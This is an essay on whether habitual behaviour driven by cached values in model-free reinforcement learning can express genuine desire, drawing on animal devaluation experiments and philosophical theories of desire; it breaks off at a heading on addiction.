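# Whether Habitual, Cached-Value Behavior Can Express Genuine Desire

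## Cached values, planning and the question about desire

A habit is a tendency, acquired by repetition, to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Most habits serve people well enough that nobody asks what the person wanted. The question comes up when a habit goes wrong. A woman sets out on her day off to visit her sister. While talking to a passenger, she takes the turn she took every working morning for six years, and she is halfway to her old office before she notices. She would say that she did not want to go there, since she had somewhere else to be and no business at the office. But nobody forced her, and she competently followed a route to a destination. Her drive is a slip, a habitual act that goes against what the person means to do at that moment.

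A desire, in the broadest sense, is a state of wanting something, though philosophers disagree about what more it takes. An action expresses a desire when a desire explains it, but an action can look purposeful even when no desire does. The woman made the same turns on her day off as on a working day, and both drives looked like the pursuit of a goal. If habit alone steered her both times, then perhaps the working-day drive expressed no desire either, and the explanation people naturally give for much of what they do would be wrong. The same doubt applies to animals and machines that learn from reward, because some of these machines act entirely on the stored results of past experience.

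### Two ways to choose an action

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn by trial and error which actions work best, gives a precise account of what acting on past experience might involve. After each action, the system receives a reward, a number that measures how well it has just done. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) defines the value of an action as the sum of future rewards expected from taking it in a given situation. A system that knew these values could choose the action with the highest one, but it has to estimate them, and it can do so in two quite different ways.

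Model-based control estimates the value of each action at the moment of choice. The agent has a model of what each action leads to and how much each result is worth, and it uses this model to compare possible courses of action and pick the one with the best result. A driver who chooses this way and hears that the road ahead is closed will take another road at once, without having to reach the barrier first. Planning takes effort because each further step ahead multiplies the number of futures to consider. Small errors in the model also add up with each step.

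Model-free learning does without the prediction. For each action in each situation the agent keeps a single number, the cached value: a stored estimate of how much reward the action brings, with no record of which outcome brought it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, compare the result to a look-up table. The agent finds its present situation in the table, reads off the numbers and acts on them. (Some theorists doubt that habits store even this much.) Experience then corrects the number after every action, and in the simplest case, where only the immediate reward counts, the correction is

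Q(new) = Q + a(r − Q)

Here Q is the cached value of the action just taken, and r is the reward that followed. The prediction error, r − Q, is the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate a, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap the agent closes with each update. A better result than expected raises the cached value, and a worse one lowers it. The full rule adds the cached value of the agent's next action to r, so an action that earns no reward by itself, such as backing the car out of the drive, gains value from later rewards.

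This lets the agent choose with little computation, and after enough experience in a stable world it also chooses well. But a cached value is a total, and Drummond and Niv point out that the agent can't subtract the part that new information has made obsolete, because it never stored the parts. A model-free driver who heard about the closed road would still set off towards it.

### The lever and the pellet

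A numerical example shows the difference. An agent can press a lever or groom itself. Grooming has a steady value of 2, and pressing earns a food pellet worth 10. The cached value of pressing starts at 0, below the value of grooming, so the agent has to try the lever once by chance. The prediction error on that first press is 10, and with a learning rate of 0.5, the cached value rises to 5. Two more presses raise it to 7.5 and then 8.75. After the first press, an agent that always takes the action with the higher value will keep pressing.

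Now an experimenter takes the agent away from the lever and makes the pellets worthless to it, for instance by letting it eat some and then making it ill. The agent then returns to the lever and can press it as before, but no pellets arrive.

A planner stops pressing the lever at once. In its model, pressing leads to a pellet, and since the illness a pellet is worth 0. Pressing is therefore worth 0, while grooming is worth 2, so the planner grooms instead.

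The cached-value agent keeps pressing the lever. It too may have learned from its illness, in that it now assigns a low value to eating pellets in the place where it ate them. But its value for pressing is still 8.75, because only pressing changes that value and the agent has not pressed since the illness. It presses, receives nothing, and lowers the value to 4.375, which is still more than the 2 it assigns to grooming. A second unrewarded press lowers the value to 2.19 and a third lowers it to 1.09, at which point the agent switches to grooming.

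| Press | Value before | Reward | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 (training) | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 (training) | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 (test) | 8.75 | 0 | −8.75 | 4.375 |
| 5 (test) | 4.375 | 0 | −4.375 | 2.19 |
| 6 (test) | 2.19 | 0 | −2.19 | 1.09 |

The pellet's worthlessness plays no part in the last three rows, so they don't show a desire for pellets fading. If the pellet had still been worth 10 but had failed to arrive, the cached-value agent would have gone through the same numbers and stopped after the same three presses. The planner would have behaved differently in the two cases, because it presses for as long as it expects a pellet worth having.

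Psychologists use this difference in a test called outcome devaluation. They make an outcome unwanted, then check whether the action that used to earn it declines relative to a control group that still values the outcome. They withhold the outcome during the test so that the animals can't learn from it. In the example, if pellets kept coming, a cached-value agent's value for pressing would rise from 8.75 to 9.375 after one press with good pellets, but fall to 4.375 with worthless ones. The two agents would soon behave differently even though neither had foreseen anything. Without pellets, any difference between the groups must come from what the animals learned before the test.

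### What the rats did

The test supported each side of an old dispute in psychology under different conditions. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a connection between a situation and a response but does not become part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in some rats and to the free food in the others. When the lever no longer delivered food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Illness or a general loss of appetite would have affected both groups alike, so the rats had evidently learned which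 food the lever brought, as Tolman's theory requires. Adams's later work supported Thorndike's view for heavily trained rats, because devaluation reduced pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* refers to a long series of replications. As Bouton (2021) puts it in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an overtrained rat keeps pressing even though it would reject the pellet if offered one.

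Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed action, meaning action that depends on knowing what it leads to and on how much that outcome is valued now. They call the second pattern habit, with the added condition that the action does not depend on the outcome's current value. In ordinary speech the word has no such condition, so a person's morning coffee is a habit whether or not she would skip it if the milk were sour.

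Repetition alone does not guarantee a habit in the narrow sense. Bouton's group trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone sounded, and a pellet was available during about half of the tones. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they had an aversion to the pellet, whereas other procedures can produce a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit did form. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. The woman's commute fits that description well, since it is the same each morning and always ends at the office.

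*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) connected these findings to reinforcement learning theory. It proposed that goal-directed action comes from a model-based system in the brain and habit from a model-free one, which it described as caching. The argument draws on the lever example. A cached value cannot reflect a change in the outcome until the animal takes the action again, and overtrained rats appear to have the same limitation. Lesion studies suggest which brain regions are involved. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, while damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front, makes even briefly trained rats insensitive to it.

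When the two systems disagree, Daw and colleagues suggested, the brain follows whichever system's estimate is more certain. Early in training, the planner makes better use of limited experience. With long training, the cached value becomes reliable, while the planner's calculations still introduce errors. Simulations based on this principle reproduced the shift to habit. They also reproduced the finding that rats stay goal-directed for longer when they choose between two actions with different rewards, or when the action closely precedes the reward. Daw and colleagues acknowledged that strictly separating the systems was a simplification, and researchers have since questioned how sharp the division is.

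A single stretch of behaviour can be partly habitual and partly goal-directed. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were later fed until they had had enough and tested without food, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. The two actions therefore gave conflicting evidence about whether the rats wanted food. A single type of action can also be mixed. In *Lecture 02*, a set of notes on philosophy and behavioural science, Butterfill (2022) discusses the finding that devaluation often reduces pressing without abolishing it, and concludes that both kinds of process guide the rat at the same time. If he is right, it is a mistake to sort actions into habitual and goal-directed ones and then ask which group expresses desire, since a rat may press the lever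 partly because it wants the pellet and partly because it has pressed so often before.

### Three readings of the question

"Did she want to go to the office?" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

The question can be about the habit's origin, that is, whether she formed it in pursuit of something she once wanted. She plainly did, since she wanted to get to work, the turn got her there, and repetition made it a habit. Drummond and Niv stress that actions turn into habits precisely because they have regularly led to good results. The overtrained rat has a similar history, since its early presses would have passed the devaluation test. The lever agent is a harder case because it made its first press by chance and never predicted a pellet. To say that its habit arose in pursuit of something it wanted, we must hold that being rewarded by a thing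 already amounts to wanting it, which is a substantial claim about desire.

Originating in a desire may also not be enough for a habit to express one. A man sets his alarm for six because he wants to keep his job, and later leaves the job and forgets the alarm. His old desire explains why the alarm rings on Monday, but the ringing does not express anything he wants. If a past desire can explain a present habit only in this way, then the woman's turn at the junction is left over from her wish to get to work and does not express a desire either.

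On a more demanding reading, a habit expresses a desire only if a present desire backs it, so that the habit would end if the desire changed. Her turn may well have met this condition on working days. She did not think about it, but she wanted to get to the office, and she might have stayed at home if she had learned over breakfast that it was closed. On her day off she had no such desire and made the turn anyway. The same movements, produced by the same stored tendency, could therefore express a desire on Friday but not on Saturday.

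Outcome devaluation looks like a direct test for backing, and habits in the psychologists' sense fail it by definition. People fail it too, as in a cinema study cited by Butterfill, where those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. How much the failure proves depends on how quickly, and by what route, a change of desire has to reach the habit. If the worthless pellets still arrive after each press, the lever agent gives up after three presses. The change in the pellets' worth has ended the habit, but only through the agent's own experience of pressing and getting something worthless. Animals have a further route. Bouton argues that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it, and that a new setting or an unexpected reward can bring it back. The woman has that route as well, since she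 notices where she is and turns round. Devaluation experiments do not decide whether the power to interrupt a habit is enough to make the uninterrupted habit an expression of desire.

On the boldest reading, the stored tendency is itself a desire, even without a plan in the background or any past pursuit. A cached value does have some of what people expect of a desire. It moves the agent to act, and its strength competes with that of rivals, as 8.75 competes with the 2 for grooming. But the value does not fall when the agent comes to dislike the pellet, and it would be the same if the lever had delivered water worth 10. Failing the devaluation test does not rule out this reading, since people can go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. The missing record of the outcome is a more serious problem, because a desire is ordinarily a desire for something. If the stored tendency is still a desire,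 then the woman had two desires at the junction. One was to see her sister. The other took her towards the office, but it is not obvious that it was a desire for the office or for anything else at the end of the road.

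## The argument that only foresight expresses desire

On one view, the woman's turn at the junction expressed a desire to be at the office only if she foresaw being there. On that view, it doesn't matter what she had wanted in earlier years or how soon she turned round. The argument for it has two premises.

1. An action expresses a desire for an outcome only if the agent does it because she represents it as leading to that outcome and values the outcome now.
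2. An agent that acts on a cached value does not act for that reason.
3. So an action that comes from a cached value expresses no desire for any outcome.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

The argument goes back to *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), in which the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson asked when scientists may explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. They proposed two criteria, summarised in *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour. An action meets the belief criterion if the agent shows that it knows how the action relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion if the agent shows that it wants the outcome. Experimenters test for desire by outcome devaluation, and for belief by checking that the devaluation affects the action through what the animal has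 learned about the action's results. Adams and Dickinson's rats met both criteria, because an aversion to one food reduced their lever pressing only if the lever had earned that food.

Heyes and Dickinson made a more cautious claim than premise 1. In a later reply to critics, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they granted that an action may fail such a test because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. They held that without a positive result, scientists have no warrant for explaining the action by belief and desire. That is a claim about evidence, whereas premise 1 is about what it takes to express a desire. One could accept the tests as good evidence and still think that some actions that fail them express desires.

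Philosophy offers more direct support. On the standard story of action, a bodily movement is an action if it is caused by a desire for some state of the world and a belief that the movement will bring that state about. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, matches the desire to the reward a planner assigns to an outcome, and the belief to its estimate of how likely the action is to produce that outcome. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, likewise describe belief-like states as representing what is probable and desire-like states as representing what is valuable. A cached value combines probability and value in a single number, so an average reward of 5 could come from a guaranteed pellet worth 5 or an even chance of a pellet worth 10.

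### Wanting and triggering

The best reason to accept premise 1 is that it separates wanting something from merely reacting to it. Sunflowers turn towards the light and mimosa leaves fold when touched, and people readily describe both as if the plant had a purpose. Heyes and Dickinson argue that explanations in terms of belief and desire will not be credible until someone can specify when they do not apply.

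Their example is a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal comes before food and has begun to peck at the signal. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the bird pecks. At first it pecks on every trial and gets nothing, so the signal stops predicting food and the pecking dies away. Once the bird has stopped pecking, food follows the signal again, and the pecking returns. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it wanted food and believed that pecking would bring it, getting food by holding back should have taught it to hold back. Instead, getting food this way revived the pecking each time. Someone who saw only the first few trials would have said that the bird was trying to get food.

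The pigeon was responding to a signal, which psychologists distinguish from habit, but heavily trained lever pressing can also fail to follow what an animal wants. In *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, Niv, Dayan and Joel (2014) trained hungry rats for 15 sessions to press a lever for a sugar solution, then made some of them thirsty instead. The solution is both food and drink, and the thirsty rats drank as much of it as the hungry ones when it was freely available. Yet they pressed less than the hungry rats when the lever delivered nothing. In a second experiment, rats learned to press while neither hungry nor thirsty. When they were later made thirsty, they drank more of the solution but did not press more for it. Niv and colleagues suggest that the bodily state during training becomes part of the situation that triggers pressing, so changing that state weakens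 the trigger, while a general increase in drive may make the animal more active. The first experiment had only 13 rats, but the results are what a defender of premise 2 would expect.

Butterfill raises a difficulty for this contrast in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*. The connections between situation and action in a habit can direct an action to an outcome, as belief, desire and intention can. An action can therefore have a goal without being guided by a representation of that goal. A defender of the argument can agree and still deny that the agent wants the goal. A desire for water ought to favour whatever action the agent thinks will bring water. Liljeholm imagines someone equally hungry and thirsty who can get food by one action and water by another. After a large meal with nothing to drink, she wants water more, and she can switch because she knows which action brings it. A trigger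 that once led to food would not help her choose that action.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), published in *Mind & Language*, makes foresight essential to agency itself. It defines an agent, natural or artificial, by its ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. It calls this property "super-explanatory", meaning roughly that it accounts for the other features that agents share. If the definition is right, a system with only cached values is not an agent, and it is hard to see how anything it did could express a desire. But an agent need not use this ability all the time. The woman still has it while she is talking to her passenger and driving from habit. To show that her turn expressed no desire, the defender still needs premise 1, which requires a model of the outcome to play a part in producing that action.

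### Wanting something for its own sake

A man may hum while he washes the dishes simply because he wants to hum, without representing the humming as leading to anything. His humming still expresses a desire, but Premise 1 seems to imply that it does not.

The defender can count the humming itself as the outcome. Liljeholm treats outcomes just as broadly, saying that any state an organism wants to reach must count as rewarding, including having waved at a neighbour. Premise 1 then requires that the man hum because he represents what he is doing as humming and values humming now. A cached value for humming would not be enough, because the same value could have come from the humming itself or from coins that people once gave him for it.

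This answers the objection, but it also shows how little of the wanting comes from foresight. Every plan has to end in something the agent values without looking further ahead. The planner in the lever example used foresight to work out that pressing the lever would bring a pellet, and so to value pressing it, but it already valued the pellet at 10.

### What the rats had to taste first

Experiments on hunger and thirst suggest that animals learn such values and store them. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then let some of them eat freely before testing them all without pellets. The rats that had eaten freely pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets when they were not hungry, before training. Without that experience, they pressed as much as rats that were still hungry. Dickinson and his colleagues call this incentive learning, in which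 an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same with thirst. For six days, 32 rats alternated between a day of thirst and a day of free access to water. Half of them tried a flavoured, energy-rich drink on the thirsty days, and the other half on the free-water days. All the rats then learned to press a lever for that drink while thirsty, in only four sessions, so the pressing had little time to become a habit. Finally, half the rats in each group got free water again, and the next day every rat had 30 minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. The table gives the presses in that test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

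| Before training, tried the drink when | Tested when | Presses, % of last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |

Quenching the rats' thirst with free water reduced their lever pressing only if they had once tried the drink when they weren't thirsty. The others kept pressing at about their training rate, even though the drink had become less attractive to them too. When the lever delivered the drink again, all the rats given free water pressed less, relative to their training rates, than the thirsty rats did.

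Lopez and colleagues also let rats earn one drink with a lever and another with a chain. The rats had tried one of the drinks when thirsty and the other when not. Once they had free water, they cut back on the action that earned the drink they had tried without thirst. The effect of the earlier tasting therefore depended on knowing which action brought which drink. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, likewise found that when thirst increased, rats pressed more only if they had already drunk the solution while thirsty.

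These results make the word "now" in premise 1 hard to interpret. If valuing the drink now means that the drink meets a need the rat has now, then the rat that is no longer thirsty but still presses at its full training rate does not value the drink. Premise 1 then implies that even goal-directed pressing expresses no desire for the drink. Heyes and Dickinson discuss rats that go from hunger to thirst and keep pressing as before because they have not tasted the foods while thirsty. They say, however, that it would be a mistake to conclude that this pressing is not intentional. To agree with them, the defender must allow that an animal can value something now by having a stored value for it, even an out-of-date one.

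A further complication is that some behaviour changes as soon as the animal's condition does. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) found that a single illness straight after a session with a sugar solution made thirsty rats perform the second of two actions less, but not the first. Well-fed rats had shown the same pattern with the lever and the chain. In another experiment, tasting the solution again after the illness reduced the first action but not the second. The researchers conclude that the learned value of the solution controls the first action, while a Pavlovian process, in which signals for food or drink directly affect behaviour, influences the action just before the reward. Dickinson and Balleine had drawn the same distinction in *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994),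 arguing that hunger and thirst act directly on the Pavlovian process but affect the value of a goal only through experience.

If they are right, responding quickly to a change in one's needs is no sign of acting for a goal, because the action that adjusted without a fresh taste was the one that depended more on signals. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a LessWrong essay, contrasts incentive learning with a similar finding, in which rats deprived of salt were immediately drawn to a cue for it, although they had never tasted salt while deprived. Researchers dispute whether a fresh taste is needed. Robert Rescorla found that rats cut back on an action after a single pairing of its outcome with illness, although they had not tasted the outcome again. Balleine and colleagues reply that his rats did not have to push a panel to reach the food, so their lever presses and chain pulls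 came closer to the reward.

### Slow correction and the second lever

The defender now has to explain why a stored value for a pellet can belong to a desire when a stored value for pressing cannot. The difference is that eating pellets in another cage can lower the value a rat stores for pellets and so make it press less, whereas only pressing can change the cached value of pressing. *An Interface Problem* quotes Dickinson and Balleine, who saw an advantage in letting experience come between need and action because it frees goal-directed actions "from the tyranny of primary motivation".

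Habits may differ from foresight only in how quickly they respond to a change in an outcome's value. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let some of them eat the pellets when they were not hungry. After moderate training, this experience reduced pressing in rats that were no longer hungry. After longer training it had no effect, which suggested that pressing had become a habit. A second experiment found that the lack of effect depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not on how much they had practised pressing. In a third, even overtrained rats pressed less after eating more of the pellets without being hungry. The overtrained rats in this study therefore did respond to the pellets' lower value, but slowly. Slowness can't explain every habit, because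 other experiments have found overtrained pressing that stayed insensitive even after the animals had experienced the outcome's new value.

Those overtrained rats changed their pressing after eating pellets away from the lever, so they must still have been relying on something they knew about pellets, which a pure cached-value agent cannot do. The slow learner and the cached-value agent therefore differ in kind, even if they give the same result in a short test. Suppose each now sees a pellet drop from a second lever. A rat that values pellets has a reason to try the new lever straight away, but a cached value for pressing the old lever provides no such reason.

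This is a better defence of premise 1 than the appeal to foresight. A desire for pellets should be able to guide any action that the agent believes will lead to pellets, and only a value attached to the pellets can do that. But the defence succeeds only if desires must be flexible in this way, and theories of desire differ on whether they must.

### Plans that contain habits

Premise 2 treats action on a cached value as a separate kind of action, but in people habit and foresight often work together. For example, a person tying her shoes can choose a whole sequence of actions for its result and then carry it out without considering each step. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give the example of a person who decides to drive to work and then makes each turn automatically.

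They tested whether such sequences could explain away the evidence that people use cached values. Much of that evidence comes from a task with two choices per round. The person first chooses left or right, which brings up a green or a yellow screen, and then makes a second choice that may earn a reward. Left usually leads to green and right to yellow, but in one round out of five this is reversed. If someone chooses left, gets the rare yellow screen, and wins, a planner would tend to choose right next time, since right usually leads to yellow. A model-free learner would choose left again, because reward followed left. People show both tendencies. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine suggested that people might only be planning, but with sequences such as "left, then left" among their options. Someone who won with that sequence would repeat it whichever screen had appeared in between, and so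 would look like a model-free learner.

Morris and Cushman therefore replaced the win-or-nothing rewards with amounts from −5 to 5, which let them distinguish planning with sequences from model-free choice. In two experiments, people showed clear signs of doing both, choosing sequences by planning and relying on cached values for single actions.

On an ordinary Friday, then, the woman may have taken the turn without thinking of the office, but only because she had earlier chosen to drive to work. The defender can accept that this turn expressed a desire, because she used foresight when she chose the sequence, and premise 2 does not apply to the steps within it, which have no cached values of their own. On Saturday she had chosen to visit her sister. If the familiar road simply triggered the old turn, the turn did not result from a choice to go to the office. If the road instead led her to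 choose the old sequence again without noticing, that choice might have expressed a desire.

Habit can also select the goal. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris reported that people use cached values to choose a goal and then plan how to reach it. Someone might go for coffee at eleven because going for coffee has usually been pleasant, and then plan carefully around a closed staircase. She represents her route as leading to the coffee, so she meets the belief criterion. It is less clear that she meets the desire criterion, because past rewards selected the goal and she may not have considered what coffee is worth to her today. A defender who denied that she wants the coffee would also have to deny that people want many of the goals they plan for. It is more plausible that she does want it and that the cached value is part of her desire. The defender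 can accept this without giving up premise 2, because the value is attached to a goal that the coffee drinker represents, much as the rat's stored value is attached to the pellet.

Planning can give way to caching further along as well. Keramati and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum*, gave people a task with three steps and found that they planned part of the way and used cached values for the rest. In the simplest case, the value of a course of action is

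value = rewards foreseen over the next k steps + cached value of what comes after

When k is 0, the person relies on caching alone, and as k grows the choice depends more on planning. Under time pressure, people planned fewer steps ahead. Premise 2 can still distinguish looking one step ahead from not looking ahead at all. But on this view, a person who looks only one step ahead wants very little. A commuter who foresees the main road, and has a cached value for being on it, would turn because she wanted to be on the main road, not because she wanted to get to work.

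### Five attempts to train a habit

It is also uncertain how much human behavior premise 2 covers. In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*, De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to produce habits in people by overtraining, as experimenters had done in rats. They ran five experiments with variants of earlier devaluation tasks, including two attempts to replicate the one published demonstration of the effect in people. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to changes in the outcome's value in any of the five. If everyday habits are like the behavior in these experiments, people who act from habit still take account of what the outcome is worth, and the argument does not apply to most of their habits.

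The defender can reply that a few laboratory sessions are a poor match for six years of commuting, and that people in an experiment have good reason to pay attention. Later work supports a version of this reply. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, had people practise pressing a particular key for each image, and then changed some of the correct keys. After long practice, people who had to respond very quickly often pressed the old key, although they could press the new one when they had more time. This was not a devaluation test, because the experimenters changed which response was correct, not what an outcome was worth. It does show that a practised response can be ready before a person has prepared the one she intends, and that an experiment that gives her time to correct it can miss the habit altogether.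 A driver deep in conversation may have plenty of time to correct a habitual turn before the junction and still not do so.

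## What theories of desire say about a cached value

A person who wants tea tends to make some, enjoy imagining it, keep thinking about it, and mind not having any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from effects like these, and theories of desire disagree about which of them belong to desire itself and which only tend to accompany it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, distinguishes three main answers: desire is essentially what leads people to act, what disposes them to pleasure, or what lets them learn from rewards. The choice matters for cached values because only some theories require a desire to guide any action that the agent thinks will serve it.

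The test case can be the cached-value agent after its illness. It would refuse a pellet in the cage where it fell ill, but it still presses the lever. If a desire is involved, it might lie in the stored value, in the system that assigns rewards and corrects that value, or only in the agent as a whole.

### Desires as dispositions to act

The most widely held theory of desire, in its simplest form, is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The definition requires only a disposition because people don't pursue everything they want. Someone may crave a mango and still not bother to go to the shop.

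On the simple form of the theory, the agent at the lever still wants pellets, because it is disposed to press and pressing normally brings them. But pressing also makes a click and wears down the spring, and the agent is just as strongly disposed to bring those about. The theory gives no reason to say that the agent wants the pellets rather than the click or the wear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory also implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter.

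Most defenders of the action-based theory therefore bring in belief. For Michael Smith, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, names Robert Stalnaker as another defender. According to Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, the underlying idea is that a state counts as a desire because of its role alongside belief in producing action, whatever it feels like.

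An agent with no beliefs about outcomes can't meet this condition for pellets. It doesn't help to credit the agent with a belief in the thin sense that it acts as if pressing brought pellets, because a belief and a desire have to explain the rest of its behaviour too. The agent presses the lever but leaves a pellet that an experimenter puts in front of it. If it wanted pellets, it ought to eat that one, and if it didn't, the belief would give it no reason to press.

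By Smith's definition, the cached-value agent does not even want to press the lever. Wanting to press would require no belief about what pressing leads to, because pressing is something the agent can simply do. But it would require a disposition to do whatever will get the lever pressed, and the agent is disposed only to do one thing in one kind of situation. Suppose the experimenter puts a bar across the lever. An agent that wanted to press, and knew how to move the bar, would move it. The cached-value agent will move it only after moving bars has acquired a value of its own.

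Warren Quinn's example of Radioman suggests that even a flexible disposition isn't enough for desire. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. He doesn't enjoy it and can't give a reason for it. We can add that he knows about plugs and batteries and will do what it takes to get a radio working. He then satisfies Smith's definition, but he hardly seems to want the radios on.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend the theory in a chapter summarised by Lauria and Deonna (2017) in *Introduction*. They argue that a high opinion of switched-on radios would not make Radioman any easier to understand, because the opinion would be just as baffling. In their view, he has only an urge and lacks the wider dispositions that come with a desire, such as a readiness to make long-term plans. In the same volume, Maria Alvarez also thinks that a desire can show itself in many ways, including in what people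 say and in the pleasures they look forward to. These replies protect the theory from the Radioman example by setting a stricter standard for desire, but the agent at the lever falls even further short of that standard than Radioman does, because its stored value shows itself only in pressing.

A different revision could allow cached values to count as desires. Dennis Stampe imagined a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose belief causes him to serve that way. He has no desire to double-fault. Some philosophers deal with such cases by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce certain actions, since causing double faults is not a belief's function. They usually mean biological functions, but if training can also give a state a function, as Fred Dretske's work on learned behaviour suggests, then a cached value might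 qualify.

### Desires as what makes something a reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and *In Praise of Desire* (2014, with Nomy Arpaly) identify desire with part of the learning system. To desire something intrinsically, or for its own sake, is to constitute it as a reward. In the earlier book, this means that the agent uses its ability to perceive or think of the thing to make it count as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning.

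Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner steps towards him, he steps back to match, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to make that step again. In that case the smile, or the approval behind it, was a reward for him, so on this theory he desired it.

The theory identifies a desire with what produces the reward, r, in the update rule for cached values. The agent's desire for pellets is whatever makes perceiving a pellet add to r. The agent learns the cached value, Q, from this reward. It would have no intrinsic desire for pellets if they added nothing to r, however high Q was. If they added 10, it would desire them even before it first pressed the lever.

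A desire can also persist when there is nothing left to learn. Once Q has reached 10, a pellet worth 10 produces no prediction error. Schroeder allows for this by treating a desire for the pellet as a lasting feature of how the reward system is organised, one that means perceiving the pellet would contribute to a learning signal. People can have desires in this sense while asleep.

After the illness, a pellet adds 0 to r, so on this theory the agent no longer desires pellets. The cached value of pressing is still 8.75, so the agent keeps pressing the lever out of a habit that an earlier desire trained. Even a habit that started with a chance press can have begun in a desire, because Arpaly and Schroeder count finding pellets rewarding as a way of wanting them, provided that the agent represents the pellets and doesn't merely receive a number. This condition matters for artificial learners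 such as actor-critic systems, in which one part learns values and another learns what to do.

The theory can sound outlandish because it implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires. Arpaly and Schroeder answer by comparing desire to water, which people learn to recognize without being told that it is H2O. People likewise identify desire by its familiar effects, and science has to find out what produces those effects.

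Pober accepts that method but argues that it supports a different conclusion. Desires move people to get things, so a desire must act before the person has the thing desired. The reward from a pellet comes after the press. Schroeder can reply that strong desires produce strong reward signals, which affect the parts of the brain that control movement. But a signal produced by receiving a reward comes too late to affect the movement that earned it. It can affect later movements by training them, but then the desire for pellets influences each later press only through the habit.

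Pober proposes instead that to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding. In one of his examples, Marge has never eaten frogs' legs and expects to hate them, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and that Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that each desired a certain taste and had a false belief about which food would provide it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate bar and that Marge acquired a new desire at dinner.

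He also points to an experiment in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues trained monkeys to press a lever for apple juice when a light flashed. In early trials, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded when the juice arrived, but later they responded to the light. The expectation of reward now came before the action, as a desire would need to.

The cached-value agent doesn't desire pellets on Pober's theory either. It has an expectation of reward before it presses, the value 8.75, but Pober also requires the brain to contain a link between the cue and the thing it predicts, and the agent has no link from the lever to pellets. Some rats may desire pellets on this theory. If the lever still calls pellets to mind, and the rat's reward system still expects them to be good because the rat hasn't tasted one since its illness, then the rat is in Homer's position, wanting a pellet that it is about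 to find disgusting.

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can share a content and differ in what the person ought to do about it. Someone may believe that tomorrow will be sunny and also want it to be. If she wakes to a grey sky, she should give up the belief, but the desire would give her a reason to switch on a weather-changing machine if she had one. His reply shows that a prediction could be *part* of a desire, but not that a prediction with no particular object could be a desire.

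### Addiction as habit or as desire

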